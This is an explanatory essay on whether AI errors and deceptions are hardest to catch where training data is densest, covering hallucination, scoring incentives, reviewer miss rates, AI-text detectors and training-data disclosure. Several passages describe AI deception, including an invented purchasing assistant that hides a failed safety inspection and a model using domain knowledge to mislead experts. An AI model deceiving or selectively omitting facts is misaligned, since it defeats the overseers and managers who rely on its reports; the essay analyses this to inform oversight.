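# Is AI output hardest to tell from expert work where training data is densest?

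## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using patterns learned from an enormous collection of human writing. That collection covers some subjects much more than others. People have written about Albert Einstein for over a century, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that large models seldom get his birthday or dissertation title wrong. Far less has been written about the dissertation of the paper's first author, the computer scientist Adam Kalai. In May 2025 the researchers asked three popular chatbots for its title, with no web search. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games",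 from MIT in 2007. None gave the correct title or year.

Each false title names real topics in computer science and is worded like a typical dissertation title, so nothing in the wording shows that it is false. A reader who had never heard of Kalai would have no more reason to doubt these titles than the real title of Einstein's dissertation.

Newer models can do the same at paragraph length. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are writers who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked several models whether the two men think the welfare of current models matters. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon replied that they do not. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replied that neither man claims to know and that both take the question seriously. Both paragraphs read as if a well-informed person had written them, but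 they cannot both be right. Yudkowsky and Soares are well known, so this problem can also arise on a single point within a much-discussed subject.

One claim about the oversight of language models is that their errors and deceptions are hardest to catch in data-rich fields, where training density is high, whereas cases like these suggest that readers should worry most about obscure subjects. Training density is the amount of text about a field, fact or style that a model met in training, and researchers usually estimate it from a stand-in such as citation counts. The claim assumes that models write most like experts in data-rich fields, so oversight would be weakest where the output looks most convincing.

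### How a model learns to write

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. In the first large stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which predicts each next word from the words before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text.

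Pre-training reduces a quantity that Kalai and colleagues write as the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a text from the training collection and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it. A model scores well by giving high probability to the kind of text that people have written. The formula has no separate term for truth, which affects the score only to the extent that the writers got things right and the model can extract the pattern behind what they wrote.

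OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article for general readers, contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows consistent rules that are easy to learn from text, and spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no rule, and the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A model that hasn't learned the date can only guess or decline to answer, so models are more prone to error on rarely mentioned facts.

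A text can therefore be fluent but false. Fluency is how natural, well formed and professional a text reads. Researchers sometimes judge it separately from truth. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the instructions for judging fluency forbid any penalty for false or unsupported claims, and they count dense technical prose as fully fluent if it is grammatical and coherent. A hallucination is a plausible false statement by a model. A hallucinated reference to a book, paper or court case is usually called a fabricated citation.

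Post-training follows pre-training and turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate outputs, and training strengthens the tendencies that produced the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on a test of correctness, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. Human preference and a test of correctness can favor different outputs, because a rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it mostly by how it reads.

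Post-training also affects what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing earns p points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests instead specify a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing scores better than declining only when the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

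The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much this matters. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but the older model was wrong almost three times as often. OpenAI attributes the difference to guessing. Training density alone would not predict it, and density matters even less when a model can look things up in documents instead of relying on what it learned in training.

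### What oversight means

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI tool to mark suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan with the tool's help, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses.

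The part of oversight most relevant to the claim is error detection, which means noticing that an output is inadequate and deciding whether to override it. According to Gaube and colleagues, its success depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them and how well the available interventions work. The claim about data-rich fields is mostly about the first of these factors, and a field can do well on one factor and badly on another. In medicine, for example, AI errors may be very convincing, but there may also be many doctors able to recognise them.

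Reviewers will increasingly face work that exceeds their own abilities. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces one definition to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, who focused on making good use of limited human oversight in training, and another to Bowman and colleagues in 2022, who focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. In a common set-up, described by Recchia and colleagues in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a weaker but trusted judge, human or machine, evaluates the output of a stronger model that nobody yet has grounds to trust.

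### The argument in three premises

Set out as an argument, the claim runs as follows.

1. **Premise 1.** Dense training data makes a model's output in a field read like expert work.
2. **Premise 2.** Reviewers catch errors and deceptions less often in output that reads like expert work.
3. **Premise 3.** Nothing that accompanies dense data, such as fewer errors, more human experts or better tools, offsets this.
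4. **Conclusion.** Oversight is weakest in data-rich fields.

Pre-training makes the first premise plausible. If a model learns to reproduce the kind of text it was trained on, more text by cardiologists should make its writing on cardiology more like a cardiologist's. But "like expert work" can mean several things, from passing as a human author to matching a professional's quality, and a model may do one without the other. Authorship detection (judging whether a person or a model wrote a text) is also a separate task from judging whether the text is correct. For example, a reviewer may know that a chatbot wrote a legal memo and still miss a case it invented.

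The second premise is based on the idea that reviewers take polish as a sign of competence. This is often reasonable with human authors, since someone who commands a field's vocabulary and conventions has usually studied the field. But a language model can produce both without having the facts right. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe how fluent language, orderly structure and superficially plausible citations hide deeper faults, while evaluators fall back on surface cues. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), UC Berkeley professor Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines", not "truth engines".

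The third premise carries more weight than it appears to, and a little arithmetic shows why. Call the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right the miss rate. The share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, the undetected-error rate, is then

undetected-error rate = error rate × miss rate.

In an invented data-rich field, a model gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers miss 60% of the errors, so 24 wrong answers get through. In an invented data-poor field, 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of them, so 60 get through. Reviewers in the data-rich field are twice as likely to miss any given error, but fewer than half as many errors get through because the model makes only a fifth as many. More would get through in the data-rich field only if its miss rate were higher by a larger factor than its error rate was lower.

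So "oversight is weakest" can refer to either the miss rate or the undetected-error rate. For the miss rate, the conclusion depends on premises 1 and 2 and the part of premise 3 about experts and tools, since experts and tools could bring that rate back down. For the undetected-error rate, it also depends on the error rate not falling too far in data-rich fields. Someone who runs a hospital or a newsroom will mostly care about the undetected-error rate, weighted by how much harm each error does. Someone worried about a rare but catastrophic failure may care more about the miss rate, because their concern is whether anyone would notice the failure.

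The error rate and the miss rate may not be independent either. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's outputs without enough scrutiny, and a good record naturally encourages it. Axios raises the possibility that people will stop checking once AI is right often enough. In that case, a lower error rate would raise the miss rate, which would cancel part of the benefit of dense data.

Deception also complicates the third premise. A model usually hallucinates because it lacks a fact and fills the gap. Deception, in the sense that matters for oversight, is output that misleads people when the model has the information to avoid misleading them. More training text about a field such as chemistry should make accidental mistakes in that field rarer. It offers no similar protection against a model whose training has left it with a tendency to mislead, and the added knowledge could help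 that model produce a falsehood that a chemist would accept.

### Two rival views

One rival view holds that oversight is weakest in data-poor fields. As a subject gets more obscure, a model's accuracy falls while its prose stays smooth, and fewer people can spot a mistake. Kalai's dissertation fits this description. So does a proposal in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tested models on French trivia and suggested that a topic's difficulty for a model may depend on how densely it appears in the training data, though the paper did not measure that density. Using a second model to make up for the missing experts may not help much. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, distinguishes producing fluent text in a language from understanding the language well enough to judge it, and rates current models far stronger at producing.

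This view fits rare subjects in common languages better than it fits rare languages. When a language is scarce in training data, the prose can suffer before the content does. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), large models writing from supplied data in Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language of eastern Germany, stayed close to the data but wrote noticeably less fluently. Clumsy sentences put readers on guard, but readers would get no such warning from an essay in good English about a forgotten Sorbian poet.

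On the other rival view, checkability and post-training matter more than density. Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can test an output without relying on a reader's impression. A program passes or fails its tests no matter how expert it looks, but no comparable test exists for advice on managing a difficult employee. Checkability also shapes the model. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Where an automatic check exists, developers can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model improves at the tasks that reviewers are also best equipped to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are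 right, an overseer could learn more from which side of that chasm a field is on than from how much text the field has produced.

The three positions overlap in some places and collide in others, as four kinds of task illustrate.

| Task | Training density | Checkability | Views that expect weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a popular language, with thorough tests | High | High | The original claim |
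| General advice on managing staff | High | Low | The original claim; the checkability view |
| Code in a rarely used language, with thorough tests | Low | High | The data-poor view |
| The history of a small town | Low | Low | The data-poor view; the checkability view |

Comparing popular code with small-town history cannot separate the effect of data density from that of checkability, because the two subjects differ in both. A fair test of density would compare popular code with rare code, or management advice with local history, using reviewers with roughly equal skill and time.

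## What "expert-like" and "dense" mean

People who say that AI output is hard to distinguish from expert work may mean that readers cannot tell who wrote it, that judges rate it as highly as an expert's, that reviewers miss its errors, or that they miss its deception. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. "Dense training data" is also ambiguous, because a model may have been trained on a huge amount of text in a field but almost none about the specific question it is asked.

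### Four meanings of "like an expert"

A few invented cases show that output can be expert-like in one sense but not in others. Suppose a model writes a clinic note in the abbreviations and half-sentences of a busy doctor. Other doctors guess no better than chance whether a colleague wrote it, but they rate it a poor note. They see at once that it names the wrong knee, and they also notice that it reports an examination that, according to the records the model had, never took place.

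A text can match an expert's in quality and still be obviously written by AI. For example, a housing lawyer asks a chatbot for a guide to eviction notices and recognizes the bullet points and cheerful closing offer of help as typical of AI. She checks the guide line by line, finds nothing wrong or misleading, and judges it as good as a colleague's.

Readers can also miss errors in work that doesn't impress them. Suppose a model copies 400 readings from scanned electricity meters into a spreadsheet labeled as AI-generated. The engineer who receives it finds the layout clumsy and thinks a trainee would have done better, but he doesn't notice that two digits in row 212 are swapped. The model misread the scan, so it wasn't deceiving him.

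Deception does not require a false statement. For example, a company's AI purchasing assistant compares two suppliers and leaves out a failed safety inspection it has read about, because its training has left it with a tendency to favor the supplier that failed. The report is labeled as AI output, and the manager finds it thinner than an analyst's. Every sentence in it is accurate, and the supplier it recommends may be the better one, but the manager never learns of the inspection.

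The claim about oversight draws a conclusion about missed errors and deception from premises about authorship and quality. Evidence that readers cannot pick out AI essays supports only the premises. Each of the four also needs a different test. An authorship test needs texts of known origin, and a fair comparison of quality needs judges who do not know the origin. Measuring missed errors requires knowing where the errors are before the review starts. Measuring missed deception also requires knowing what information the model had, and the easiest way to ensure this is to supply that information.

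All four depend on the reader. A housing lawyer may quickly find faults in a legal memo that satisfies a tenant. For oversight, the relevant reader is whoever reviews the work in practice, in the time they have for it.

### How many errors get through

If *e* is the error rate and *m* is the miss rate, the undetected-error rate is *e* × *m*. The figures below are invented and more lopsided than those in the earlier example. Each field produces 1,000 outputs, and reviewers accept every correct one.

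| | Data-rich field | Data-poor field |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 2% | 30% |
| Miss rate (*m*) | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 4 | 180 |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 16 | 120 |
| All accepted outputs | 996 | 820 |
| Undetected-error rate (*e* × *m*) | 1.6% | 12% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 1.6% | 14.6% |

Once again, reviewers in the data-rich field miss errors at twice the rate, yet fewer errors get through. The bottom row matters most to someone who relies on reviewed work. It comes from dividing the errors that get through by everything that reviewers accept:

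share of accepted outputs that are wrong = *e* × *m* / (1 − *e* + *e* × *m*).

In the data-poor field, about one approved output in seven is wrong. In the data-rich field it is about one in 62.

No miss rate in the data-rich field could reverse this result. Because *m* cannot exceed 100%, *e* × *m* cannot exceed *e*, so reviewers who approved everything in that field would still let only 20 errors through. A data-rich field can have the higher undetected-error rate only if its error rate exceeds the data-poor field's *e* × *m*, which is 12% here. Anyone who argues that more errors get through per output in data-rich fields therefore has to show that models still make a fair number of errors there.

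Real reviewers also reject some correct work. If those in the data-poor field rejected a tenth of it, 120 errors would still get through, but the accepted total would fall to 750, and 16% of it would be wrong. A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so a low miss rate in a study shows skill only if reviewers also rejected little correct work, meaning that their false-alarm rate was low.

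Error rates don't reflect how much people use a model in each field. If the data-rich field produced 7,500 outputs for every 1,000 in the data-poor field, 150 of them would be wrong and 120 of those errors would go undetected. An organization counting its failures would then find the same number in both fields, even though oversight of each output would be no weaker than before. A difference in use that large is plausible between everyday programming and the grammar of a rare language.

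Severity works the same way. With *N* outputs and an average harm *h* for each undetected error, the expected harm is *N* × *e* × *m* × *h*. At equal volume, the expected harm in the two fields would be equal if an undetected error in the data-rich field were 7.5 times as harmful on average. It would also be equal if the data-rich field had three times the volume and 2.5 times the harm per error. But errors within a field can differ greatly in severity. If one of the 16 errors is a tenfold overdose and the other field's 120 are wrong dates in local history, the data-rich field is clearly more dangerous. Reviewers may also miss grave and trivial errors at different rates. Calculating the expected harm separately for each grade of severity and adding the results would give a more careful estimate.

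### Density of what?

Training density can refer to a fact, a topic, a style, a language or a whole field. Density can differ widely between these levels within one sentence of output.

For a single fact, density is how often the training text states it, but a model can be reliable or unreliable on the same fact depending on how someone asks about it. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognize a fact equally well from both ends. OLMo2-13B, a model whose developer publishes its training data, accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but struggled with the statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The researchers counted names directly in the training text and tested marriages, siblings, twin towns and shared borders. Models did better when the frequent name came first and the rare one second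 than in the reverse order. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. The study measured how density affects a model's errors and involved no reviewers.

Topic and style are also separate. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labeled the pages in a web collection of 200 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. They gave each page one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorial or user review. They then measured how well a page's topic predicts its format, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and got about 0.10. A model can therefore train on a lot of text about health with little of it in academic form, and learn academic form mostly from other subjects.

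That independence helps explain fabricated citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for papers on a marketing technique, cited "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with authors, journal, volume and page numbers. The format is correct, but the paper does not exist. The reference seems to combine names and phrases from several real studies. Academic text is full of references in this format, so training data for the style is very dense, but no training text could have described this paper because nobody wrote it.

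This case could support the claim that dense data hides errors, if density is measured for the style or for marketing as a whole, or the rival view that models are most dangerous where data is thin, if density is measured for the individual fact. A study that compares "data-rich" with "data-poor" material has to specify the level at which it measures density, or its result can support either side.

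Data density also varies by language. Scarce text in a language can make a model's prose clumsy even when the content is right, as in the earlier example of Upper Sorbian. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses Wettig and colleagues' topics and formats to compare Romanian text with text in other languages, and adds six levels of education, from preschool to postgraduate.

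Education level would be useful for fields as well. The claim concerns output that reads like an expert's, so the relevant text on cardiology is presumably what cardiologists write for each other, not diet tips or school worksheets about the heart. Wettig and colleagues' labels are too coarse to separate these. Their health topic covers both expert and popular writing, mathematics falls under science and technology, and mining shares a category with agriculture. The labels suit their purpose of choosing better training data, but they are a poor measure of how much expert writing a model was trained on.

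### Measuring density and its stand-ins

The most direct way to measure density is to count how often something appears in a training collection that anyone can search. Researchers indexed 11 terabytes of text, searched for every known name of each person, place or thing in a large database, and added up the matches for each. About two-thirds of those with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

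Counting mentions by searching for a name is error-prone, because the search cannot distinguish two people with the same name and misses references such as "she" and "the company". In *LMEnt* (2025), hyperlinks identify 115 million mentions of people, places and things in a collection of 3.6 billion tokens. The total rises to 400 million with software that also links plain names and expressions such as pronouns to what they refer to. Individual facts are even harder to count. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses rules to judge whether a sentence is likely to express a fact, but these would miss a fact spread over two sentences.

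The errors are worst where text is scarce. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out names with a count of zero, because a zero may only mean that the software failed to link a mention or that the collection does not cover it. This precaution is reasonable, but it removes the cases with the least data from the comparison. The study also distinguishes how often a thing appears from how often a particular name for it appears. A model may answer questions about a city well when they use its current name but poorly when they use an old one.

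How dense a field appears depends on which collection a researcher measures. Entertainment makes up 8.1% of Wettig and colleagues' web text, and health makes up 6.5%. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) used a similar classifier on another filtered web collection, where the shares are 10.3% and 8.5%.

Researchers who cannot search the training text often use popularity instead. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test for hallucinations, combines page views, links, article length and other figures to estimate how well known something is. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked one such measure by comparing Wikipedia page views for 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products with how often each was mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models. The rank correlation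 averaged 0.76, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

That figure overstates how well page views track mentions, because the sample consisted of the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned of each type, and almost any measure of fame can separate extremes. Among the least mentioned, the correlation fell to 0.10 on average, and for people it was practically zero, so page views are almost useless for ranking little-known people by how often they are mentioned.

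Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appeared in GPT-4.1's training data, but kept to computer science because citation habits differ between fields. Testing the claim about oversight requires comparisons across fields, where citation counts are least comparable. Niimi also collected the counts in October 2025, though the model's knowledge cutoff was June 2024, so they include citations that could not have been in its training data.

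The crudest proxy for training data density is to label a whole language "high-resource" or "low-resource" according to how much text exists in it. These labels can't show whether a model's training data covers a particular subject. English is high-resource, but many subjects have almost no English text about them.

### Why more text need not mean more skill

Even an accurate count of web pages would not show what a model learned from, because developers filter and re-weight their text before training. Science and technology make up 4.1% of Wettig and colleagues' web collection. A filter that favors educational pages raises their share to 15.8%. In a mixture the researchers designed to raise scores on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions, it is 26.3%, while sports and fitness drop from 7.3% to 0.1%. So two developers can start from the same web pages and end up with training data that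 is densest in very different fields.

Different models can also learn different amounts from the same amount of text. *NanoKnow* (2026) measured how often the answers to test questions appeared in the training data of nanochat, a small open model. The larger version was more than twice as accurate on frequent answers as on rare ones. The smaller version showed no such pattern, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to store the facts. Even when the researchers gave the model documents containing the evidence, it still tended to do better on answers that were frequent in training.

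Post-training further weakens the link between data density and expert-like output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve a model's mathematics without more human-written mathematics. Companies also pay specialists to write examples, and a few thousand of these could improve a model's work in a field with little public text. Counting web pages would capture neither effect. Post-training can also affect style separately from knowledge, since a model that learns a confident, orderly manner from human ratings can use it in fields where it knows very little.

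Synthetic data, meaning training text that an AI model wrote, distorts counts in another way. If a developer has a model rephrase one paragraph a thousand times, the training collection contains a thousand statements of the same claim, all from one source. The repetition may help the new model reproduce the claim, but it does not make the claim more likely to be true. If the original paragraph was wrong, the new model trains on the mistake a thousand times. Human writers copy each other too, but independent authors sometimes disagree, which gives a model at least some evidence about disputed points.

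### Closed training sets

For most of the models people use, nobody outside the developer can do this counting. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score for disclosing the properties of training data was 15%. Eight companies disclosed nothing about the data's size, languages or subjects, and gave outsiders neither access to it nor enough detail to reproduce it. Three more disclosed only the size. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness, although IBM scored full marks for disclosing its training data's properties.

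New laws have done little to fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does not require the exact mix of sources and lets companies give the amount of data as one of three very broad ranges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, from a mixture that includes public web pages, data from partners, synthetic data and human-generated text, which does not show whether the model was trained on more cardiology than tax law.

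Many summaries omit even what the template requests. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no company had named the specific websites it crawled, and most did not say which version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they had used. Knowing the version would at least have let researchers search the same pages. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to lack one. It gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, typical grades for the large companies. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's own disclosure law also gave only broad descriptions.

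Direct measurements therefore come mostly from open models such as OLMo, which are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Researchers can apply counts from an open collection to other models, as He and colleagues did with versions of Llama and Qwen, but they do not know how much of that collection overlaps with the models' training data. They can also ask the model itself. Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger OLMo model which of two things was more popular, and its answers had a correlation of 0.80 with the real counts, slightly better than page views. Among rarely mentioned things, the correlation was 0.31, which was still better than page views but weak.

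### What rises along with density

Even perfect counts would not show whether dense data makes output more expert-like, because other things vary with the amount of text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) gives an example from the training data of OLMo 2, where larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62). A model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country as the larger one will often be right without having learned the area of either. An observer could easily mistake those correct answers for knowledge of geography learned from dense data.

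Fields differ in more ways than countries do, including in how many experts they have. A subject with a large literature usually has many people who can spot mistakes, which should lower the miss rate, but there are exceptions in both directions. The web has a great deal of diet advice, most of it written by people who are not nutritionists. Chip manufacturing employs many specialists, but much of what they know stays inside their companies. Comparing these two subjects could help separate the effect of expert reviewers from the effect of the amount of text.

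In programming, code also tends to be easier to check where training data is denser. Popular languages have more tutorials and better testing tools. If reviewers catch most errors in Python, the tools may be the reason, and the result would be weak evidence of how well reviewers resist convincing prose.

Contracts, radiology reports and reference lists have fixed forms, which a model can copy from relatively few examples. These forms also leave much less room than a personal essay does for the slips of tone that reveal an outsider. If reviewers miss more errors in contracts than in essays, the cause could be the fixed form rather than the amount of legal text in the training data.

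The model's skill may be the hardest of these to separate from density, because it changes which errors remain. Suppose reviewers in both of the table's invented fields catch 80% of easy errors and no hard ones. In the data-poor field, 225 of the 300 errors are easy and 75 are hard. Reviewers miss 45 easy errors and all 75 hard ones, a total of 120, or 40%. In the data-rich field, the model has learned to avoid most errors of both kinds, especially easy ones, so 5 easy and 15 hard errors remain. Reviewers miss 1 easy error and all 15 hard ones, a total of 16, or 80%.

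The miss rate has doubled, although the reviewers are no worse, the prose is no more persuasive, and there are fewer hard errors than before. A higher miss rate in a data-rich field is therefore weak evidence that expert-sounding text makes reviewers less careful. To test this, researchers would have to put the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of a text and see whether reviewers miss more of them in the polished version.

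## Telling AI writing from expert writing across fields

If premise 1 holds for authorship, AI text should be hardest to identify in the fields where models had the most text to learn from. Researchers have tested how well software and people identify AI text in various genres, disciplines and languages, but they rarely measured how much text of each kind the models had trained on. Relating most of this evidence to training density therefore requires a rough guess about which fields are data-rich. The evidence also covers only authorship, not correctness.

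### Three genres and three detectors

In 2026 the research organization Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, three commercial programs that judge whether a person or a model wrote a text. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 authors, divided evenly among bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. All the passages date from before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model also wrote a second passage on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words, such as "write a short story about a lost dog."

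Of 297 plainly prompted passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. The detectors missed far more of the imitations, especially in scientific writing. The table gives the share of imitations that each detector failed to flag as AI.

| Detector | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 5% | 19% | 29% |

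Each figure comes from 99 passages. The gap between fiction and science appears with every detector and every model, but its size varies. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations and 12% of Claude's 33. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate across all imitations from 10% to 6%.

This seems to support the claim, because scientists publish a great deal of text that models can learn from, but the results for plainly prompted passages don't fit. If training on scientific papers were enough to make a model write like a scientist, detectors should have missed its ordinary scientific prose more often than its ordinary fiction. Each detector missed at most one of 99 passages in either genre. The models wrote more like the scientists after seeing about 2,500 words of samples, but they didn't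 do so by default. Training density may affect how well a model can imitate experts without much affecting how it writes when nobody asks for an imitation.

Epoch AI did not measure density, and fiction is hardly a data-poor genre. The difference between the two genres could have other causes.

### Density or rigid form?

The rigid form of scientific prose may make it easier to imitate than fiction. A few samples may give a model most of what it needs to pass as a particular chemist, while a novelist's habits are harder to pick up.

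Comparing the same form across disciplines helps to separate the two explanations. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology to sound better and more human. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 70% of the rewrites in computer science, 74% in chemistry, 86% in political science and 92% in theology. GPTZero flagged fewer, but the order of the fields was the same. Because all the texts are abstracts, their form cannot explain the differences.

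However, some of the recent originals may already have contained AI text. Pangram flagged 27% of the unedited theology abstracts and only 2% of those in chemistry, and nobody knows how many of the authors had used a chatbot. The abstracts from 2013 to 2015 allow a cleaner comparison, because they predate such tools and Pangram flagged none of the originals. On Pangram's scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), the rewrites of these older abstracts averaged 0.70 in chemistry and 0.68 in theology, so the gap between those two fields nearly disappears. Political science averaged a similar 0.72, and only computer science differed much, at 0.57.

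Computer science may well have the densest training data of the four fields, since so much of it is free online. But Karr and colleagues did not measure this, and one unusual field out of four is weak evidence for the claim. The difference also shrank when Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article instead of editing the old one, with average scores of at least 0.95 in every field. As in Epoch AI's test, text that a model wrote in its own way was easy to detect whatever the subject.

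Wording may explain part of what remains. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with more long words and more standard academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores, with correlations of about 0.3. Among the recent abstracts, those with more numbers and symbols tended to score slightly lower. This may be because a text full of formulas contains less ordinary prose for a detector to analyze.

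Rigid form does not predict the results well in Chinese either. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compares five kinds of Chinese text, and detectors did best on law in all eight comparisons. Literature and news were generally harder. Legal writing is at least as formulaic as scientific writing, so a fixed form cannot always be what makes AI text hard to detect. Literature's position is also roughly the reverse of fiction's in Epoch AI's test. However, *C-ReD* (2026), another Chinese test, used language models as detectors and found that they had trouble with highly structured text such as academic writing. The ranking of genres seems to change with the language and the detector.

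Detectors can also mistake human scientific prose for AI writing. The best detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) caught all of the scientific text by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 93% of that by Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it correctly labeled only 76% of human paragraphs from arXiv, an open archive of scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 165 human scientific passages as AI.

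In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic English before and after professional editing and found even larger disagreements. Individual detectors wrongly flagged anywhere from 0% to 100% of the human texts. The same edits raised the AI score in some detectors and lowered it in others. Because detectors are this inconsistent, poor detection in one field may reflect the detector more than the quality of the AI's writing there.

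The makers of the detector Pangram explain its results in ways that don't depend on training density. Aerts (2026), in *How does Pangram work?*, says that assistant models have to write clearly and helpfully, and that training ingrains these preferences so deeply that they are hard to suppress. In The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*, Max Spero argues that models may be better than the average person at grammar and logic but are far more uniform. Spero also calls the detector a black box, so his explanation is an informed guess about what it picks up. Both accounts fit the high detection rates for text from plain prompts, because post-training can give a model the same style in every field.

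Pangram's development choices could also explain some of the gap between fiction and science. The company announced a significant improvement on creative writing in version 3.1, and Epoch AI tested the later version 3.3.2. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) examined version 3.3.2 using samples from the sources in its training set. They list self-published books, Project Gutenberg and creative writing from Reddit among those sources, but for science they list only abstracts, not full papers. If that balance is typical of the whole training set, Pangram was trained on more fiction than text from the body of scientific papers. This would not explain why GPTZero, which relies on how predictable the wording is, has the same weakness.

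### Readers who know how AI writes

People with the right experience can identify AI writing as accurately as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired native English speakers to judge 300 articles, half written by humans and half by AI. The human articles came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the rest to match the human articles' titles, subtitles and lengths. Five of the readers often used language models for writing work such as editing and copywriting. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, which o1-pro had written.

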